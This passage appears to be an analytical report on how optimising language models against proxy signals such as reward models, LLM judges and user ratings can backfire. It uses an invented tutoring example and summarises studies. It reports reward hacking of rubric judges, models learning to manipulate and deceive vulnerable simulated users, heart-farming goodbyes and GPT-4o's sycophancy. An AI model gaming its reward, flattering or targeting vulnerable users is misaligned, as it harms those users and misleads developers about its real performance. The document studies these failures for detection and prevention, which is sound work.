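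Until it has more experiments, the company could use an early version of the outcome itself, such as a short unassisted quiz after one week. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that such measures are often hard to improve on, though they mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decisions as the long-run outcome. They also warned that these measures can perform poorly for new products and radical changes, so a quiz that works for small revisions of the tutor may not work for a completely retrained one.

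## What optimisation does to a signal that agreed with the outcome

Suppose that the tutor company's trial goes well. Across its versions of the tutor, the judge score rises and falls with test scores, so the company begins to optimise the tutor against it. The agreement can still break down in three ways:

- *Selection on error:* the replies with the highest scores owe part of their lead to the judge's mistakes.
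- *New behaviour:* optimisation moves the tutor into behaviour that no arm of the trial contained.
- *Gaming:* the tutor raises the score by exploiting how the judge works, without teaching any better.

### The highest scores are partly luck

Best-of-n shows selection on error most simply. Suppose the tutor drafts 16 replies to each message and sends the one with the highest judge score. The signal is the judge score, and the outcome is how much the reply helps the student learn. Assume that both follow a normal distribution across drafts, with a correlation of 0.5, and measure each in standard deviations above the average draft. Then

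outcome = 0.5 × signal + remainder,

where the remainder is unrelated to the signal. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Because the choice depends only on the signal, the remainder averages zero in the chosen reply. The outcome therefore rises by 0.5 × 1.77 ≈ 0.88 standard deviations.

| Drafts | Gain on the signal | Gain on the outcome |
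|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

To see where the rest of the signal's gain comes from, write the signal as the outcome plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of the outcome. If the outcome has a variance of 1, the signal has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the best of 16 drafts scores 2 × 1.77 ≈ 3.5 points above average. Only 0.88 of those points are real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors: the real share of the lead is

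Var(outcome) / (Var(outcome) + Var(error)),

which is a quarter in this case. Scoring the winning reply again with the same judge wouldn't reveal the luck, because the same wording would probably lead the judge to the same mistake.

In this model the company gains less than the scores indicate, but more selection never makes the outcome worse. If selection on error were the only problem and all errors were normally distributed, overoptimisation would only waste computing time.

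### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, for which extreme values are more common. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

In an invented example, the judge scores 99% of replies perfectly. The other 1% contain a phrase that confuses it and adds a bonus to the score, which may be ten points or many thousands. The bonus has nothing to do with how good the reply is. If any draft contains the phrase, the draft with the largest bonus wins, and on average it is an ordinary reply. If no draft contains the phrase, the best reply wins. The average gain on the outcome is then the chance that no draft has the phrase, multiplied by the gain from a perfect judge:

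| Drafts | Chance that no draft has the phrase | Gain on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00 |

With four drafts the judge is almost as good as a perfect one. With 1,000, students gain nothing, although the winning scores are enormous.

Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the signal is the outcome plus an independent error, and consider only replies whose signal exceeds some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the outcome's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average outcome of those replies returns to the average of all replies as the threshold rises. A huge score almost certainly reflects a huge error, so it provides no information about the outcome. If the error instead has sufficiently light tails and the outcome has no upper limit, the average outcome keeps rising.

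They also tested two open reward models on random text, and the larger one on ordinary chatbot replies. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous, but its scores on chatbot replies looked approximately normal, with no sign of heavy tails. This is reassuring but indirect, because they could observe only the scores, not the errors. Their theorems on light tails also assume that the error is independent of the outcome, which they think is probably false in practice.

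### Behaviour that the trial never covered

A judge without any random error can still mislead once the tutor does something new. Suppose that the judge adds one point for every hundred words of explanation, and that an explanation of L hundred words changes the later test score by 2L − 0.5L² points:

| Words | Judge score | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
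| 150 | 1.5 | +1.9 |
| 200 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 600 | 6.0 | −6.0 |

A trial with arms at 50, 100 and 150 words would give a trial-level correlation of 0.99. The company would then train on the judge score, and the tutor would write longer and longer explanations. Past 200 words, making an explanation longer does harm, and a 400-word explanation is no better than none.

Baker's distortion argument was about the direction in which optimisation first pushes. In this example that direction is right, and the harm comes from going too far. The example is realistic in one respect, because Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

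### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure

To study how far is too far, researchers need a measure of how much optimisation has changed a model. The usual choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

P(y) is the probability that the optimised model writes reply y, Q(y) is the same probability for the original model, and the sum covers all possible replies. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is how many times as likely the reply has become. KL is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimised model's replies, and it is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose half of the original tutor's replies open with praise, and the optimised tutor writes only those replies, in the same relative proportions. Each has become twice as likely, so KL = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

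For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. (It is strictly an upper bound, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out.)

Training usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which should keep the model near replies that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty fails when scores are heavy-tailed. If the model writes a reply with an enormous score t with probability c/t, its average score rises by about c, however rare the reply is. With heavy tails, the KL divergence added by this change shrinks towards zero as t grows. A model can therefore reach any average score while remaining almost identical to the original and almost no better for users. The result shows that such models exist, but training won't necessarily find them.

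A light-tailed or bounded reward, such as a score from 1 to 10, rules out this failure. But it wouldn't fix best-of-n in the example of the confusing phrase, because every reply with the phrase would still get a 10 and beat a good reply that got a 7.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the large model's score, without having people judge the results. The small model's score was the signal, and the large model's score stood in for the outcome.

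They described the outcome as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural scale: in the first table above, the gain on the signal is about 1.3 times d in every row. Normal errors alone would therefore give an outcome that rises in a straight line. The measured outcomes rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted them well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

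R is the gain over the original model. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly the outcome improves at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down.

To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α / (2β) and R = α² / (4β).

The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning,

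α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1 and d = e^(α/β − 1).

Putting this back into the formula gives R = βd at the peak, and the gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. (The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the start.)

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5 (KL = 6.25), which takes about 1,400 drafts. Stopping at half that distance captures three quarters of the maximum gain and takes only about 12 drafts. For reinforcement learning, half the peak distance captures about 85% of the maximum. A company therefore gives up little of the gain by stopping early, but it can lose all of it by optimising far past the peak.

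The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between the signal's slope and α mostly to selection for the reward model's errors, and the bend, β, mostly to replies unlike those it was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also improved the outcome. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

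Two of their findings make KL less useful as a measure of safety. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same outcome, so a KL limit that is safe for one method means little for the other. A KL penalty also did not improve the outcome at any given KL. It worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

If the developer instead collects new preferences and retrains the reward model at k evenly spaced points, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a total gain of

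k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Fresh data would thus reduce the damage from new behaviour but leave the loss from selection on error unchanged. This extrapolation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The outcome was GPT-4's choices between replies. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems more robust than either formula, though the outcome again came from a model.

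Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. In their theoretical model, the outcome varies across replies with standard deviation σ, and the gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given message. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. As in best-of-n, the best of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is log 601 ≈ 6.4, so optimising beyond a KL of 6.4 could not raise this upper limit.

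In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and much smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With the smallest of these models, the peak outcome closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) clearly failed. Collecting more of the same comparisons therefore has steeply diminishing returns. The experiments tested best-of-n and a reweighting of stored replies that imitates reinforcement learning. The paper leaves human preferences and actual training to future work.

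A flawed signal doesn't always produce a peak. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Drawing on earlier analysis, he lists other possible curve shapes, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement. The flattery example earlier in this report shows an immediate decline. A company therefore can't assume from the initial rise in the published curves that a little optimisation is safe.

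### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually compare reward models by *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better reply the higher score. If the errors are normal and independent of the outcome, accuracy determines both the correlation ρ between score and outcome and the gain from optimisation. The formula for the probability that two effects have the same sign, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, also gives the accuracy for pairs of replies. An accuracy of 67% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and a gain of 0.88 standard deviations from best-of-16, and 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 and a gain of 1.43.

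Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts results in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the outcome, with the other nine as signals, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a language model against each signal and calculated the resulting gain in the outcome as a share of the gain from optimising directly against the outcome.

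The correlation between accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems harsh, but accuracy left roughly 40% to 60% of the variation unexplained, and signals with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. Heavier optimisation caused almost no decline when one reward model was used as the outcome, while nearly every signal led to a decline when another was used. The 90 pairs all come from the same ten reward models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs.

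The choice of replies used to measure accuracy also mattered. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n compared middling replies with poor ones, while those for reinforcement learning compared excellent replies with middling ones, probably because reinforcement learning pushes the model further towards high scores. The tutor company should therefore check whether its judge can tell a very good explanation from a fairly good one, since an optimised tutor will mostly write those.

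Even perfect accuracy may not be enough, because it ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose the judge gives nonsense a 1 and every sensible reply between 8.9 and 9.1, always in the right order. A competent tutor writes almost no nonsense, so nearly all its replies score about 9, and training gets only a weak signal about which are better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that such small differences slow training. If V is the variance of the scores across replies that the starting model is likely to write, the time needed to raise the outcome by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). A variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

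They also proved, for a simplified language model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of replies wrongly. In this extreme case, the inaccurate model must still give high scores to a few very good replies. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, when the proxy separated the replies more clearly.

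Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. The same judge can also be good for training one tutor but not another. A weak tutor that often writes nonsense would learn quickly from the judge in the example. If the company replaces the underlying language model, a signal that trained the old tutor well may barely change the new one.

### Gaming a judge with a known weakness

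Gaming doesn't require a large change in behaviour. Wahi describes a system that identifies defects and explains its findings. After a change to the prompt made the explanations use a judge's preferred vocabulary, the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Usually nobody knows in advance what a judge's weaknesses are, so it is hard to tell when a model has started to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding the weakness themselves. One judge scored each reply against a rubric, and another checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The reward was

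clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

They trained a small language model on this reward with four features and two sets of tasks, instruction-following and medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to produce the feature and the reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, it never learned to produce the feature, perhaps because its replies rarely contained it.

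The model exploited some of the judge's weaknesses much sooner than others. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit the judge's preference for particular words at around step 116 and its preference for self-praise at around step 478. The model exploited features earlier when they tended to accompany good replies early in training, although this pattern rests on only six runs. This makes validation harder, because a feature that accompanies good replies also makes the judge look accurate in existing data.

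Training with the bonus for self-praise sometimes left the model worse than it was before training. On a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. Training on the clean score raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. Such damage could go undetected when another language model judged the answers. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored this way, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained model and 10.3 for the original.

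### Checking a training judge against a stronger panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that judges make on their own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same replies against the same rubrics but played no part in training.

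On the original model's replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly given credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
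|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in these percentages may partly reflect a lack of further progress rather than more gaming. A criterion can count as newly credited because the judge happened to make a mistake, and such mistakes form a larger share once real improvements run out. The scores are easier to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

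The judges' mistakes were mostly mundane. They gave credit when a reply met only one of a criterion's two requirements, only implied a claim, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. Both training judges made these kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many mistakes.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the model could also exploit the rubric. On medical questions, when the panel used the rubrics, it favoured the model trained with the stronger judge over the original on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it favoured the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

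A plausible cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After training, replies were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't test whether changing this balance would help, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

The panel that exposed these failures is also made of language models, so it may share blind spots with the training judges, even though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other when given rubrics. The two verdicts on the medical model conflict about which replies are better, and the panel's judgements can't show which is right. The rubric may reward padding, or the models may undervalue thorough answers when they have no rubric. Resolving this would require measuring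 an outcome, such as whether people who read the replies make better medical decisions. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

Because the panel is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write replies with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those replies with and without the rubric. During each run, the gap between the two closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it would be only as good a guide as the panel.

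### Harm confined to a few users

When users provide the signal, a model can manipulate them to get better ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users in ways that earned good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

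Training on ratings can teach a model to target vulnerable users for manipulation without any rule about whom to target. Manipulation raises the rating from a vulnerable user and may lower it from others. If the conversation contains clues about which kind of user is present, the model gets the highest average rating by manipulating only when those clues suggest a vulnerable user. The experiments used simulated users, so they show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens with real people.

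An average can easily hide such harm. Suppose that 2% of the tutor company's students are so anxious about mathematics that they'll give five stars to any tutor that tells them they needn't practise. The optimised tutor learns to do this, and these students' later test scores fall by 20 points. If the other students' scores don't change, the average falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the company would need about 39,000 students per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Reading conversations may not help much either, since a random sample of 100 students has a 13% chance of including none of the anxious ones.

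If the company had measured anxiety before the trial, it could compare the anxious students directly. With 1,000 students per arm, about 20 in each arm would be anxious, and the standard error of the difference between their mean scores would be √(20²/20 + 20²/20) ≈ 6.3 points. A fall of 20 points would be about three standard errors, so the trial would probably detect it. But the tutor's behaviour may depend on a clue that nobody recorded, in which case the company couldn't make this comparison.

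## Testing a signal under increasing optimisation

After a successful first trial, the tutor company still doesn't know how far it can optimise the tutor for higher judge scores before students stop benefiting. To find out, it needs a trial that compares versions of the tutor it has optimised to different degrees.

### A staged trial

For each candidate signal, the company does the following:

1. Build several versions of the tutor, optimised against the signal to increasing strength and otherwise identical.
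2. Randomly assign each student to one of these versions or to the unoptimised tutor for four weeks.
3. Give the later test in every arm.
4. Decide beforehand which results would stop it from going further.

Best-of-n is convenient for this because n alone sets the strength of optimisation and the company doesn't have to train anything. But if the company plans to release a trained tutor, it has to test trained tutors, such as copies saved at several points in the training run. KL divergence isn't comparable between the two methods, so a good result for best-of-16 is weak evidence that a tutor trained to the same KL divergence will also do well.

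For the arms to be otherwise identical, they must also answer at the same speed. A tutor that drafts 64 replies may take longer to answer, so the company should slow the other arms to match. Otherwise, the trial will also be testing the effect of delay.

Testing all the optimisation strengths at once is quickest, but it exposes students to the strongest version before anyone knows whether a mild one is safe. The company can instead test the mildest version first and start each stronger one only after the previous one has passed. Three stages then take at least twelve weeks, and each stage needs its own unoptimised arm, because students who join just before the exams may differ from those who join in January.

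### Best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64

Suppose that the company tests three strengths of optimisation against the judge score. The distance d from the original tutor, which is the square root of the KL divergence, is then about 0.80, 1.35 and 1.78. Suppose also that the effect on the later test follows the best-of-n formula with invented constants, d(0.20 − 0.08d), in standard deviations of individual test scores (20 points):

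| Version | d | Judge score of chosen reply (standard deviations above average) | Effect on the test (standard deviations) | Effect on the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.109 | 2.2 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 0.124 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 0.102 | 2.0 |

The judge score keeps rising, but the benefit to students peaks at d = 0.20 / (2 × 0.08) = 1.25, or about 12 drafts.

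About 1,500 students per arm are enough to show, with 80% power, that each version beats the unoptimised tutor. Showing that best-of-64 is worse than best-of-16 takes about 33,000 students in each of those two arms, because the difference is only 0.022 standard deviations. With 1,500 per arm, best-of-64 would appear better than best-of-16 about 28% of the time. Even fitting the formula to all four arms would give the company only a 58% chance of detecting that the curve bends.

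Detecting a large failure takes far fewer students. If the second constant were 0.16 instead of 0.08, the three effects would be about +1.2, −0.5 and −3.0 points, and about 360 students per arm would be enough to distinguish best-of-4 from best-of-64.

The company doesn't need to know exactly where the peak is. In the first example, best-of-4 gives students 2.2 of the 2.5 points available at the peak and uses a third as many drafts.

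The sample sizes above assume a curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to a large reward model's scores for single replies. Nobody has shown that students' results after hundreds of replies follow the same curve. The benefit might level off, or optimisation might cause harm from the start. The comparisons between arms remain valid whatever the curve's shape, but the sample sizes could be wrong.

Some evidence comes from outcomes that a computer can check. Frick and colleagues took problems with verifiable answers, drew up to 32 replies to each, and tracked how often the reply selected by a reward model was correct. On programming problems, many reward models led to overoptimisation, meaning that selecting from more replies eventually gave worse code. One model scored a working program higher than a faulty one only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The tutor company could run a similar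 test on whether worked solutions are correct before involving any students.

### A stopping rule

The company should write the stopping rule before it starts optimising, because the judge score will rise at every stage and anyone who wants to continue can cite that rise.

For example, the company could recruit 1,500 new students per arm at each stage and continue only if the 95% interval for the effect on the test excludes a loss of more than 1 point. The standard error is 0.73 points, so the optimised tutor must beat the unoptimised one by at least 0.43 points in the data. These are the chances that a version passes its stage, if the trial gets that far:

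| Signal | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (effects of +2.2, +2.5, +2.0) | 99% | >99% | 99% | 98% |
| Fails under pressure (+1.2, −0.5, −3.0) | 84% | 11% | <1% | <1% |
| Worthless (no effect on the test) | 28% | 28% | 28% | 2% |

The rule almost never stops the good signal, and it stops the failing one by best-of-16 about 90% of the time. Students would therefore rarely use the version that lowers their scores by 3 points.

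Because the rule doesn't show where the peak is, the company should also decide in advance which version it will release. A sensible choice is the weakest version that passes, unless a stronger one is clearly better. The company can add other grounds for stopping, such as a clear fall in scores among students who were anxious about mathematics at the start.

### Nine reward models judged by public votes

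Frick and colleagues compared signals by training a model on each one, although they used only one strength of optimisation. Their base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of the nine reward models scored the replies. For each reward model, the highest-scoring reply to a prompt became the preferred example, and another reply, drawn at random, became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the base model on each reward model's pairs. The procedure was otherwise the same, so apart from chance, differences in the public votes came from the choice of reward model.

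A reward model's size was a poor guide to how well the model trained with it would be rated. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated of the nine trained models. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a rating 31 points higher than training with the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

The researchers also looked for cheap measures that would have predicted these results:

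- *Accuracy on human preferences*, meaning how often the reward model agreed with a voter about two replies, was the best predictor. The overall correlation with the final ratings was 0.77.
- *Accuracy on verifiable answers* was somewhat less predictive. Mathematics was the most informative subject.
- *Agreement on the ranking of 20 existing language models* had almost no correlation with the final ratings.
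- *Scores on RewardBench*, an earlier benchmark for reward models, were negatively correlated with them.

With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many combinations of measures and subjects, so the best correlation is probably inflated. The negative result for RewardBench should also be interpreted cautiously, because they selected reward models that did well on it. A benchmark that can't separate the best reward models can still identify bad ones.

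A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings better than its average result did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit any weak area. If so, the tutor company should pay particular attention to the topic its judge grades least accurately, even if the judge does well overall.

The votes that decided the ranking are themselves a signal. People voted soon after reading two replies, and nobody followed up to see whether the preferred reply had helped them. People may prefer a reply that does them no good, as in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for writing style, the reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes slightly less well, while their accuracy on verifiable answers predicted them as well as before. The votes therefore seem partly to reflect style. The experiment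 is good evidence about which reward models lead to popular replies, but it doesn't show that popular replies benefit people.

### Meta's heart emoji

Meta's test of training on hearts used real users and optimised for hearts more strongly in successive arms, but its reported results include no outcome other than the signal itself. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and was clearly positive or negative. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with retention in the usage data and users seemed to give them to encouraging replies. A rise of ten percentage points in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Thumbs-down, which they also considered, was associated with 7% lower odds.

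The reward for hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Rewards for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first two rows below come from live use and the last two from fixed sets of prompts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
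| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The chatbot evidently learned to imitate the ends of conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The strongest version sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn, for example to a user typing gibberish.

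Han and colleagues noticed gaming only at the highest weight. But by their figures, the milder version already had about 60% of the strongest version's increase in goodbyes and only 35% of its increase in hearts. The gaming had started at the lower weight, and the strongest version made it easy to notice. This is a good reason to include a version stronger than any the company intends to release.

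Removing the goodbyes wouldn't show that the remaining gain was worthwhile. If replies with "bye" still attract twice as many hearts, two extra goodbyes per hundred replies would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28% rise in hearts. Most of the gain probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

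A 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. If the relation between hearts and retention in the usage data were causal, this gain would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. Detecting such a change would take more than a billion users per arm if about half of them normally stayed. Measuring retention would still have been worthwhile, because the new tone or the loss of helpfulness might have had a much larger effect than the extra hearts.

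The researchers thought the weight of 0.1 was the better compromise, and proposed rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. That could stop the pointless goodbyes, but it relies on another reward model, which would also need validating.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

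The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed, among other things, how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI published no experiment that separated these causes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

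Before the release, OpenAI had given the new model to a small, randomly chosen group of users in an A/B test. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The results of the A/B test and most of the automated tests were favourable, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

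The A/B test couldn't reveal the problem because its measures were mostly other forms of the same signal. If people like flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, which will then do well on ratings and side-by-side preferences. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Usage is a different kind of measure, but people may also use a flattering chatbot more. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

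The tutor company would make the same mistake if it trained on session ratings and then compared the tutors by session ratings. It needs to give the later test in every arm. It also needs to test the complete tutor it plans to release, because changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. To measure the effect of rewarding ratings, it can add an arm with all the other changes but no reward for ratings.

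OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good. The tutor company could add a similar check to its stopping rule. Several teachers would read conversations from each arm without knowing which arm they came from, and the company would pause the trial if the teachers independently described the same worrying change. Their judgements would be subjective, but they could reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

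### Paying people to game a score

People can also game a signal when something they want depends on it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) studied this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use apps that record how applicants use their phones and turn the records into credit scores. Some borrowers have learned which habits raise their loan limits. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so their app estimated characteristics such as income and paid people according to the estimate.

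They first recorded people's normal phone use in weeks without incentives. In other weeks, they randomly offered payments for changing a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. Comparing these weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming.

The model behind the estimates is simple. Suppose that a person normally does something x₀ times a week, that the score pays β for each extra time, and that changing the number to x costs the person ½c(x − x₀)² in effort. The person gains most from stopping when the next change costs as much as it pays, which gives

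x = x₀ + β / c.

The researchers estimated c at 0.591 US cents for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts. An ordinary prediction rule for income paid 0.625 cents per call and deducted 0.395 cents per text. The model therefore predicts about one more call and about eleven fewer texts a week.

The score becomes less accurate because some people can game it more easily than others. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. If everybody changed their behaviour by the same amount, such as by sending eleven fewer texts, the researchers could correct the score by adding a constant.

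An ordinary rule chooses its weights to fit the behaviour in the records. The robust rule chooses them to fit the behaviour that people will adopt once the rule is in force. With one behaviour, it minimises the average of

(y − β₀ − β(x₀ + β / c))²,

where y is the correct payment, β₀ is a constant and c varies between people. The robust rule for income reduced the deduction for outgoing texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and kept most of the payment for calls. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

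The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like a high earner, or like someone with another characteristic. They randomly varied which rule applied and whether participants could see it. These are the typical errors in the payments, averaged over three characteristics:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.70 | $3.75 |
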